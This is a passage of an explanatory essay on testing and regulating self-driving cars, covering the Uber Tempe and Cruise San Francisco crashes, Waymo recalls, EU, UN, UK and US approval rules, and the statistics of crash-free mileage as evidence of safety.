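Waymo has partly met this objection by bringing in auditors. According to Waymo (2025), the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD spent several months examining Waymo's safety case program and the program through which its staff assist cars remotely, comparing both with industry standards and best practices. This audit checks whether the company follows a sound procedure, but it doesn't replace an independent test of the car. Waymo also has a crash record that covered 270 million autonomous miles by September 2026, according to Waymo (2026), though a company about to launch its first driverless car has no such record.

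Another objection is that prototypes put other road users at risk. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, is among those that want to keep prototypes off public roads until the country has detailed safety and performance rules. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, replies that federal agencies normally base such rules on technical standards written by private bodies. Engineers still needed road tests to develop those standards, so a ban would cut off the evidence that the rules depend on.

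This is a fair point about detailed performance rules, at least as things stood in 2020, but it is a weaker argument for letting companies begin testing whenever they like. Even without a finished standard for automated driving, a state can ask how a company will keep its test drivers awake and watching the road.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was on its second lap of a test route, with one operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

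The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it didn't correctly predict her path. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it could not avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, leaving that to the operator. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

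The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also found that Uber's testing unit had an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras filming its operators but rarely checked what they were doing. It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of AV testing.

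A public track test would probably have caught the fault in the software. According to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the findings, Uber hadn't programmed the car to react to jaywalkers. Michigan's licensing test includes a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and Singapore's first test includes a dummy that steps out where pedestrians shouldn't cross. The test would have had to come before supervised road testing, as it does in Singapore. A test required only before driverless service would have come too late, because Uber was still developing the system.

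The supervision also failed. Uber expected its software to make mistakes and relied on an operator to correct them. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact. On a track with an examiner present, though, the operator would surely have been attentive, and the car might even have passed if the rules had let the operator intervene.

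The NTSB's recommendations would leave testing to the developer but have an outsider check how the developer protects the public. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require each company to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the plan before issuing a permit. It did not recommend a track test.

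Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Urmson's process, but it began only after a death, and engineers shouldn't need a crash to learn that people cross roads between crosswalks. Defenders of self-testing can rightly say that Uber did it badly, but a law that leaves testing to developers also allows careless developers to test their own systems.

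### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In a recall notice filed with NHTSA, Cruise explained that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The software therefore tried to move the car out of traffic when the car should have stayed still.

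California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said at the time that it had shown officials the full video. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. That November, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 fine.

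A track test could have exposed the driving fault only if someone had thought to check what the car would do with a person trapped beneath it. The scenarios in Michigan and Singapore mostly test whether the car avoids the first impact. In Michigan's test, a car that hits the dummy has already failed, so the examiner has little reason to watch what it does next. Cruise's own engineers evidently missed the problem too, even though they knew how the software decided when to pull over.

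After the crash, the scene was easy enough to reproduce with a soft dummy, and a public examiner could have added it to the test for every company. Under self-testing, Cruise could correct its own fleet, but other developers would know to check theirs only if they learned what happened after the car first stopped, and Cruise left that out of its reports.

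## The case for combining track tests, audits and monitoring in service

Uber and Cruise failed in several ways, and no single check would have caught them all. A track test could have shown that Uber's software wasn't ready for jaywalkers, but it would have taken an audit of the company to learn that managers rarely looked at the footage of their operators. Cruise's fault came to light only in service, because nobody had thought to test what the car would do after a collision.

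Supporters of a combined approach care much more about having outsiders examine all the evidence, including what the company produced, than about who owns the track. European approval rules already work this way. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer and the approval authority choose the test site together. It can be any facility that reproduces the vehicle's operating conditions, or the road itself.

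### One hazard under the United Nations method

The UN forum on vehicle standards has built its rules around the New Assessment/Test Method. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes the method's five "pillars": simulation, track tests, real-road tests, an audit, and in-service monitoring. The tests come from a catalogue of scenarios. Each pillar is meant to catch different failures, for example in how a vehicle responds to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

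**The scenario catalogue** helps testers avoid overlooking hazards. Experts imagine some of the entries, and others come from crash records and recordings of ordinary driving. The entry for the van would list what can vary, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's pace, the light, and how far ahead the pedestrian comes into view. No company or country records enough traffic to fill a catalogue alone, so the European research project SUNRISE has developed a way to search separate databases from one place. According to DGITM (2025), the French government's transport directorate, the UN work also includes about ten essential scenarios that are common to every use and that testers must cover.

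To pass under the EU rules, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car need only reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

The requirement doesn't specify how far ahead of the car the pedestrian appears, so whoever chooses that distance largely decides how hard the test is. The rules' emergency braking formula assumes that a car takes 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, then slows by 6 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h, such a car needs about 20 metres to stop, but only about 14 metres to slow to 30 km/h. If a pedestrian appeared 14 metres ahead, the car could hit them at 30 km/h and still meet the requirement. If the pedestrian appeared 8 metres ahead, braking alone wouldn't be enough, and the car would have to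 slow down before it reached the van.

Simulation is used to test rare combinations of conditions, such as a running pedestrian on a wet road at dusk. Engineers can vary the scene to find the distance at which the car starts to hit the pedestrian. They can also estimate risk by multiplying each scenario's frequency by the chance of a crash and its likely severity, then adding up the results. Suppose a fleet meets a pedestrian emerging from behind a van once every 100,000 kilometres and crashes in one simulated encounter out of 200. This hazard would cause an average of one crash every 20 million kilometres. The estimate is unreliable if the simulator is inaccurate, so the EU rules require the manufacturer to compare its simulations with physical tests.

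**The track test** checks that real sensors detect the pedestrian and real brakes respond in time. A soft dummy emerges from behind a real van, at speeds and distances that the authority selects. The authority must also check how the system responds to faults, so it could cut the signal from a sensor and run the scene again. The EU's minimum list of tests includes a standing pedestrian who comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves away, but it includes a hidden pedestrian who crosses the car's path only in the tests for parking facilities. To stage the van scene on a street, an authority would have to use its power to add scenarios.

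Examiners use the real-road test to look for poor behaviour in ordinary traffic. They can't send someone out in front of a car on a public street, but they can watch how it passes parked vans. The car should slow down or move over where a person might emerge, but it shouldn't crawl past every van. A car that did so might do well in the track test with a dummy pedestrian and still hold up traffic.

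**The audit** checks for weaknesses in the company's safety management system, meaning how the company finds hazards, trains staff, tracks faults and releases software. For the van, auditors could ask who is responsible for the hazard, which test runs support the company's claims, and whether engineers repeat those runs after changing the software. In the EU, a certificate for the management system lasts at most three years, and the authority must withdraw it if it finds major failings that the company doesn't immediately address.

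**In-service monitoring** is meant to catch what the earlier checks missed, such as a child on a scooter who enters the road faster than any test dummy did. Manufacturers in the EU must report a crash without delay if someone needs medical help. They have a month to report a newly discovered hazard that was serious enough to make them modify the system. Engineers can then add the scooter scenario to the test catalogue and test for it.

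### What the rules require in 2026

Governments have adopted different amounts of this method.

| Rules | Who runs the track test | Who picks the scenarios | Do the developer's own results count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, in force | The authority or its designated testing body runs or witnesses it | The rules set a minimum, and the authority can add more and chooses the speeds and distances | Yes, but simulation can't replace the required physical tests |
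| UN, adopted in June 2026 | The assessor, if a confirmatory track test takes place | The developer for its own tests, the assessor for confirmatory ones | Yes, they are the main evidence |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Act leaves this to later rules | The Act leaves this to later rules | The Act doesn't exclude them |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer, if it wants one | The manufacturer | Yes, and no authority has to accept them before launch |

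The EU rules are the most demanding about physical tests, but they cover only automated parking and vehicles that run in a set area or on a set route. Until this year, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type annually. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible, but only for automated parking. A self-parking car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people who cross its path, including those who were hidden. This is stricter than the rule for streets, presumably because a slow car can stop in a few metres. Member states can still regulate how approved vehicles operate in their traffic.

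The United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain all voted for the UN's Global Technical Regulation on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A yes vote obliges a government to put the regulation through its own rule-making process, but not to adopt it. According to the United Nations, UN Regulation 185 is still in its objection period and will take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

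Neither text relies on the track as heavily as the EU rules do. Under a late amendment to the global regulation, most of the track-test clauses apply "when confirmatory track testing is conducted or required", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The assessor uses a confirmatory test to check the developer's evidence. In April, governments and industry were still discussing how far such tests should go. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal from the standards body SAE that they verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing, and one from the European Commission that the assessor be allowed to draw scenarios from the system's description and safety claims, and to test at or beyond the edge of its operational design domain. The Commission also accepted that these tests could be virtual.

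The Commission's version is better in one respect, since rerunning a developer's tests can show that the results are accurate but not that the developer chose the right tests. An assessor who is allowed to test outside the design domain can find out what the car does there. But if the assessor runs all the tests in the developer's simulator, the check still depends on the developer's model of the world.

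Britain's Act requires a minister to authorise a vehicle before it can legally count as self-driving. The minister must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally, and the safety principles must be written with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act also makes it a crime for that company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, which is relevant to a case like Cruise's. The government had planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

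The United States has federal crash reporting but no federal approval stage. NHTSA has been seeking to renew its reporting requirement for automated driving in a streamlined form that reduces the burden on companies. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) requested comments on a study of how 81 existing safety standards apply to unconventional vehicles, particularly AVs. The study would help a company certify a car without a steering wheel, but the standards don't cover whether the car detects a pedestrian behind a van. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* also asked how the UN regulation might relate to future domestic action. If the United States adopted the regulation under self-certification, a manufacturer could assemble and sign off the whole safety case without prior approval. Sidley, a law firm, reports that the draft required periodic external audits, so an outsider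 would at least see how the company manages safety.

### Auditors who read the developer's documents

Combining track tests, audits and monitoring in service gives outsiders more evidence to check, but much of that evidence still comes from the manufacturer. The European Commission's rules address this through spot checks. The manufacturer can keep its confidential analysis at its own offices, but it must let the authority inspect it there. The authority must also verify that the manufacturer follows the processes it describes.

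Spot checks are better at finding widespread errors than isolated ones. Suppose an assessor picks 20 of a developer's scenarios at random and reruns them. If 10% of the developer's results are wrong, the assessor has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 18%. A skilled assessor would do better by concentrating on the most likely weaknesses. But no sample of a developer's scenarios can include one that the developer left out, and Cruise's dragging fault probably involved such a scenario.

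Defenders of audits can rightly reply that a track examiner with a fixed list of scenarios faces the same limit and knows less about the software. The audit should therefore cover how the company looks for missing scenarios as well as the scenarios it already has. Penalties for withholding evidence also help, but they don't help an honest company discover what it has overlooked.

### Gaps that every test shares

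Using several checks can also create false confidence, because simulation, track tests and road tests take their scenarios from the same catalogue. If the catalogue omits a scenario, all three may miss the faults it would reveal. If each check missed 10% of faults independently, only one fault in a thousand would get past all three, but with shared scenarios the number could be higher.

Even with the van in the catalogue, each group of testers may assume that another has covered the difficult part. The simulation team might give the software a pedestrian that is already identified, leaving detection to the track crew. The track crew might use a standard dummy in daylight and leave bad weather to the road test. It might then stay dry for the two weeks of the road test. An auditor would find three completed reports, although nobody had checked whether the car could detect a pedestrian in a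 dark coat on a wet night.

The remedy is a safety case that links every claim to particular evidence, with one assessor reading all of it. EU rules push manufacturers towards this by requiring them to show that the vehicle remains under safe control in conditions the tests didn't cover. The assessor in the example should therefore ask for evidence about wet nights. This is a good argument for putting a single authority in charge of the whole assessment, even if several organisations carry out the tests.

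The assessor also needs to know how safe the system must be. EU rules give an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. Op den Camp and de Gelder acknowledge that engineers still have to turn phrases such as "competent" driving into numbers. They describe a method in which expert assessors rate human drivers, but its developers have so far shown only that it can work for following distances on motorways. For the van, an authority would have to decide for itself how early a competent driver would slow down.

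### Authorities without enough specialists

An authority needs people who understand software safety, simulation and statistics, and small countries may struggle to hire them. Type approval eases the problem by letting countries rely on one another's approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the draft UN regulation's competence requirements would apply to authorities that receive another country's approval, and Britain replied that they would apply only to those granting it. Small countries can therefore avoid repeating the work, but one weak authority could let a poorly tested vehicle into many countries, and a manufacturer might look for the least demanding authority.

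Authorities can hire outside testing organisations, and the EU rules require assessors to show that they know the main standards for automotive software safety. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in November 2026 the UN forum also had a guidance document to consider, meant to help authorities and inspectors apply the rules consistently. Guidance may help a small team ask better questions, but the team will still need time to read thousands of pages of evidence.

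Monitoring gives the receiving countries another chance to find problems. Under the EU rules, the authority that granted an approval must share the manufacturer's annual safety report with the other authorities, which can ask for the supporting data. An authority that couldn't have judged the simulator can still notice that a model keeps hitting pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, though only after people have been hit.

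## What public roads reveal, and how many miles it takes

Anyone who monitors a fleet in service has to wait for rare events. American drivers cover about 90 million miles per road death. A fleet with twice that death rate would probably drive its first 20 million miles without killing anyone. Defenders and critics of road evidence therefore both need to know how many miles without a death count as evidence of safety.

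### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a vehicle has the same small chance, p, of crashing in every mile it drives. Its chance of finishing one mile safely is 1 − p, and its chance of finishing n miles safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is almost exactly e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose the vehicle has driven n miles without a crash. If its true crash rate per mile is p, the chance of such a run is about e^(−pn). The usual cut-off for calling a run implausible is a 5% chance. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the chance reaches that cut-off when pn is about 3, or p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, a crash-free run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

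*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to AVs. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that it was no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

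Crashes are much more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, or 3.8 with an estimate of the unreported ones. If the human rate is taken as 3 per million, a fleet needs a million crash-free miles to show that its own rate is no higher. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argued that crashes might therefore be the better measure, because seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal when no human is driving. Using crashes as the measure works only if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's.

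A fleet with no crashes needs the fewest miles. After one crash, it needs about 1.6 million miles instead of one million to support the same conclusion. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, and by how much, takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving any improvement at 95% confidence. A fleet only 5% better would need 215 billion miles.

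### What 1,000 miles can establish

A public examiner could drive one car for 1,000 miles in about 40 hours at city speeds. The table gives the chance of at least one crash in a test of that length and in two longer ones, assuming the test route has the same mix of traffic as the vehicle's normal driving.

| True crash rate | 1,000 miles | 100,000 miles | 1 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per million miles (about human) | 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
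| 30 per million miles (ten times worse) | 3% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 per thousand miles (a thousand times worse) | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The short test reliably catches a terrible system, and some real software is that bad. *TeraSim* (2025) tested an open-source driving system in simulated traffic and estimated about 4 crashes per thousand miles, even though the system had perfect information about its surroundings. At that rate, 1,000 miles of driving would produce at least one crash 98% of the time.

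But a system that crashes ten times as often as a human driver would finish the same test without a crash 97% of the time, compared with 99.7% for a system as good as a human. A crash-free result hardly distinguishes the two, so ordinary driving of this length can't show that a system is good, though it can reveal a bad one.

If the test is extended to a million miles, even a system as safe as a human driver will almost certainly crash at least once, so the examiner has to compare crash rates instead of failing every vehicle that crashes. An examiner who can't wait that long can make dangerous situations more frequent than they are on the road, either by staging them or by using importance sampling in simulation. Otherwise, a large fleet can accumulate the miles on public roads.

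### What Waymo's miles now prove

Waymo has done this on a scale that seemed a long way off in 2016. The newest large study of its crash rate, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 by Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a review of the research, reports that the study sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes that injured someone also fell by a statistically significant amount.

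An earlier Waymo study, covering 7.1 million miles, found that overall, Waymo's cars were in 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer police-recorded crashes, compared with human benchmarks. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, so a benchmark based only on reported crashes would be too low. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the Waymo study corrected for underreporting and for differences in vehicles and roads.

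Such a percentage is more certain when it is based on more crashes. Suppose a fleet has 9 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 45. That is an 80% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 91%, so the fleet is clearly safer. If the fleet also has one serious-injury crash where human drivers would have had five, the reduction is again 80%, but the interval runs from a 99% reduction to an 11% increase. A fleet can therefore drive enough miles to show that it has fewer minor-injury crashes than human drivers, but not enough to show the same for serious injuries.

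Waymo's own researchers wrote these studies, so outside checks matter. Insurance claims are a useful check because people outside the company make them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the latest cars, which have modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The check isn't fully independent, though, because Tilia Gode and Trent Victor, who co-wrote the 56.7 million-mile study, also co-wrote the first of the insurance studies.

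*Where ADS Crashes Differ* offers another check on Waymo's results without using mileage figures. It uses the crash reports that every operator of driverless cars must file with the federal government, and compares the mix of crash types with the mix among human drivers. If Waymo has cut intersection crashes more than other crashes, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The mix is consistent with Waymo's results. This can't show that the total has fallen, since a fleet could crash twice as often with the same mix, but the agreement would be an odd coincidence if Waymo's crash rates were badly wrong.

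Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets where they have driven.

At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance can't show that an autonomous system is safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a system's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven 270 million miles by September 2026. The human rate rose to about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, about 224 million miles without a death would be enough.

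But those thresholds assume no deaths, and the human rate counts everyone who dies in a crash, whoever caused it. A speeding driver who hit a stopped robotaxi and died would therefore count against the robotaxi fleet. With one death, the required distance rises to about 354 million miles at the 2022 rate and 435 million at the 2013 rate. The national rate also includes motorcycles and country roads. Kalra and Paddock note that leaving out motorcycles would lower the human rate and increase the miles needed.

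Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show that it has a lower death rate than human drivers, except on the most generous assumptions, but it may before long. If its true death rate were a fifth of the 2013 human rate, it would have an 87% chance of proving that it was safer after about 580 million miles. Its fleet had driven 200 million miles by February 2026 and 270 million by September. At that pace, it would reach 580 million in about two and a half more years.

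A newcomer has far fewer miles to use as evidence. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Motional launched driverless taxis in Las Vegas with Uber on December 2, 2026, after more than a million autonomous test miles in the city. Even if all those miles had been free of crashes, they would show only that the crash rate was probably no worse than 3 per million miles. For deaths, they would rule out only a rate more than 275 times the human one. People also supervised the cars during those miles and may have prevented crashes that the software would have had alone. TÜV SÜD independently audited how Motional assesses safety, which makes sense for a company that hasn't yet driven enough miles to show much about its safety.

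### Stopped school buses

Driving in public also reveals specific faults, sometimes long before they cause a crash. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. Waymo's cars were designed to stop, and they also had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles.

In August 2025 Waymo issued software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car with this software that had stopped or slowed for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while children might still be crossing. The first known case was on September 22, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 in response to media reports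 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17, and the next month recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

Any proving ground with access to a school bus could have staged this situation. The hazard was not obscure, since the cars already had a response to it. But the examiner would have had to test the August version, because the fault had not appeared in earlier ones, and keep watching after the car stopped. As with Cruise's dragging fault, the danger came after a stop that might have looked like the end of the test.

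Ordinary test driving would have been a poor way to find this fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14, when its fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, according to an NHTSA figure reported by CarScoops. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Police surely missed some cases, but a 1,000-mile drive would still probably not have revealed the fault. A staged test with a bus could have revealed it in an afternoon if the fault occurred in a fair share of encounters.

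The fix didn't end the problem. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to the car's request for help, according to the NTSB. A test of the car alone would have missed the agent's error. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix.

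Austin's schools recorded 19 school-bus violations by Waymo vehicles and Atlanta's recorded six, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. School Bus Fleet notes that human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations that Austin's school district reported in one school year. However, Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so the comparison means little without knowing how many stopped buses each group met.

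### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo's strong record on city streets was weak evidence of how it would perform on freeways.

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix. Five more did the same on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an area of active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the May events: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume it on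 June 25.

On November 5 three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on purpose. California's DMV barred Waymo from all the state's freeways from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard" to the public. The DMV had concluded that the incursions kept happening despite corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too and filed another recall. In late November it was still working on the remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

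A proving ground with a long, fast road could stage a line of cones and a closure sign, and Waymo's engineers had very likely thought of roadworks. But the cars might well have passed a simple version of this test. To reproduce the May fault, testers might have needed to add a second hazard that made the gap between the cones look like the safer choice. After the June fix, an outside examiner could have varied the cones, signs and surrounding traffic before the cars returned, but nobody required this. Waymo brought them back on its own judgment, and only the November incidents showed that the problem remained.

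The crash-rate studies would have missed the closed-lane events, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. But a vehicle that enters a closed lane can endanger the people working there. Regulators who want early warning need reports of such incursions as well as of crashes, which are rarer and come later.

The incursions also expose a weakness in the formulas, which assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Seven cars with the same software met roadworks on the same day and made the same kind of mistake, so counting them as seven independent events would give a falsely precise estimate of the risk. A clean record over 100 million miles on familiar streets is also weaker evidence than it appears, because many of those miles aren't separate tests of the software, and a new kind of closure can make many cars fail in one night.

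### Water and a police officer's hand

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads. Waymo responded by narrowing the operational design domain, keeping its cars away from places and weather where such floods were likely while engineers worked on the software.

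Singapore's test centre has a flood zone, so at least one public examiner had considered flooding. However, the centre's small circuit leaves little room for a vehicle to approach the water at 40 miles per hour, and a slow test would have missed a fault that Waymo linked to faster roads.

Another November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. A Waymo obeyed the officer's signals, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. The recall is meant to make the cars respond better to such commands. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this recall and the closed-lane recall cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. Testers can easily put a person in uniform at a mock intersection, but they are much less likely to have a van block the car's view of that person at the wrong moment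 unless someone has seen it happen. Waymo's recall filings help testers design such scenarios because they explain what the car did and, in most cases, why.

### When the software changes

Critics of road evidence object that a fleet's total mileage combines miles driven by many software releases. Each release can behave differently from the last, as the August 2025 release did when it encountered a school bus. On this view, most of Waymo's 270 million miles are evidence about software that is no longer in use.

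The objection is serious for rare events. At the 2026 pace, a version that ran on the whole fleet for two months would cover about 20 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 reported injuries and 0.2 deaths. That is enough injuries to notice if the new version is much worse, but too few deaths to make a useful comparison.

A reasonable reply is that people already have some evidence about a new version, because its engineers have kept most of what worked and run it through the old tests. A researcher who had worked on the same problem made this argument in statistical terms in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its miles. The researcher thinks it more realistic to ask how much those miles add to the confidence people already had, and mentions later work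 that allows for changes in the car or its use.

Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a new version crashes about as often as a human driver, at 3 crashes per million miles, and think there is a 10% chance that it crashes ten times as often as that. After 1,000 miles without a crash, the chance that the version is worse falls only to 9.8%. After 100,000 miles without a crash, it falls to 0.7%. If the engineers had started out only 50% sure, the same 100,000 miles would leave a 6% chance.

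Miles driven on earlier software can therefore help justify the starting confidence, even though they don't directly measure the new software. If the injury rate has stayed low across dozens of releases, that is evidence that the company is good at producing safe ones. But someone has to choose the starting figure, and the developer has an interest in choosing a high one. The researcher warns that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on how confident people were before the driving began. A regulator who hasn't seen how the company tests its changes has little reason to accept the company's 90% figure.

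Confidence in a version's overall crash rate also doesn't rule out a new fault in one situation. The August release could have matched its predecessors on every measure of injury and still driven past school buses. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known case and the completed fix. A regulator who waited for the new version's crash record would not have found the fault there, because none of the cars that passed a bus hit anyone.

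## What a controlled course can reveal

On a closed course, an examiner can stage a dangerous encounter instead of waiting for a fleet to meet one. The findings depend on which encounters the examiner picks and how closely the props and programmed drivers resemble real traffic. The University of Michigan's Mcity assessment is unusually well documented on both points. Liu and colleagues published two papers on it in October 2026, explaining how they chose the test cases and what happened in them.

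### How the competency test chooses its cases

Each of the 14 scenarios in the Behavioral Competency Test checks one driving skill. In most of them, the AV has to deal with one other road user, such as a car turning left across its path. In one, it only has to respond to a traffic light turning yellow. The collision types the scenarios cover made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. The tests are designed for daylight, dry weather and a 30 mph speed limit.

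For a cut-in, the risk level depends on how hard the AV would have to brake. Suppose the AV is going 4 metres per second (about 9 mph) faster than the car that cuts in. If it brakes at once, the deceleration it needs is v²/2d, where v is the difference in speed and d is the gap. With a gap of 10 metres, that is 0.8 metres per second squared (m/s²), a light touch of the brakes. With 3 metres it is 2.7, and with 1.5 metres it is 5.3, close to an emergency stop. With 1 metre it is 8, which is more than the limit of about 7 that the researchers give for a dry road.

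In 11,701 cut-ins recorded in ordinary driving, about one driver in ten braked harder than 1.96 m/s², where medium risk begins, and about one in a hundred braked harder than 4.41 m/s², where high risk begins. In the example, the 10-metre gap is therefore low risk, the 3-metre gap medium and the 1.5-metre gap high. The researchers leave out the 1-metre gap as impossible, and cases that need braking of less than 0.27 m/s² as trivial.

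The test has 783 cases across 14 skills, including 36 for cut-ins. The AV runs each case three times because its software and the test equipment both vary from run to run. If it collides even once, it fails that skill.

The 95% confidence level that the researchers attach to a pass depends on their assumption that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure among those similar cases to zero. Their own results give some reason to doubt this assumption. In a scenario where a car turns right in front of the AV, the software they tested braked and avoided a collision in two runs of one case but crashed without braking in the third, although the starting conditions were almost the same each time. Three runs are also too few to reliably catch an occasional failure. A car with a 10% chance of crashing in a particular case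 will get through all three runs 73% of the time.

The other car in the cut-in test also follows a script. It holds a constant speed and doesn't react to the AV, whereas a real driver might speed up or give way. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) treats the absence of real human behaviour as a general weakness of closed-track tests that better equipment doesn't remove.

### Where Autoware crashed

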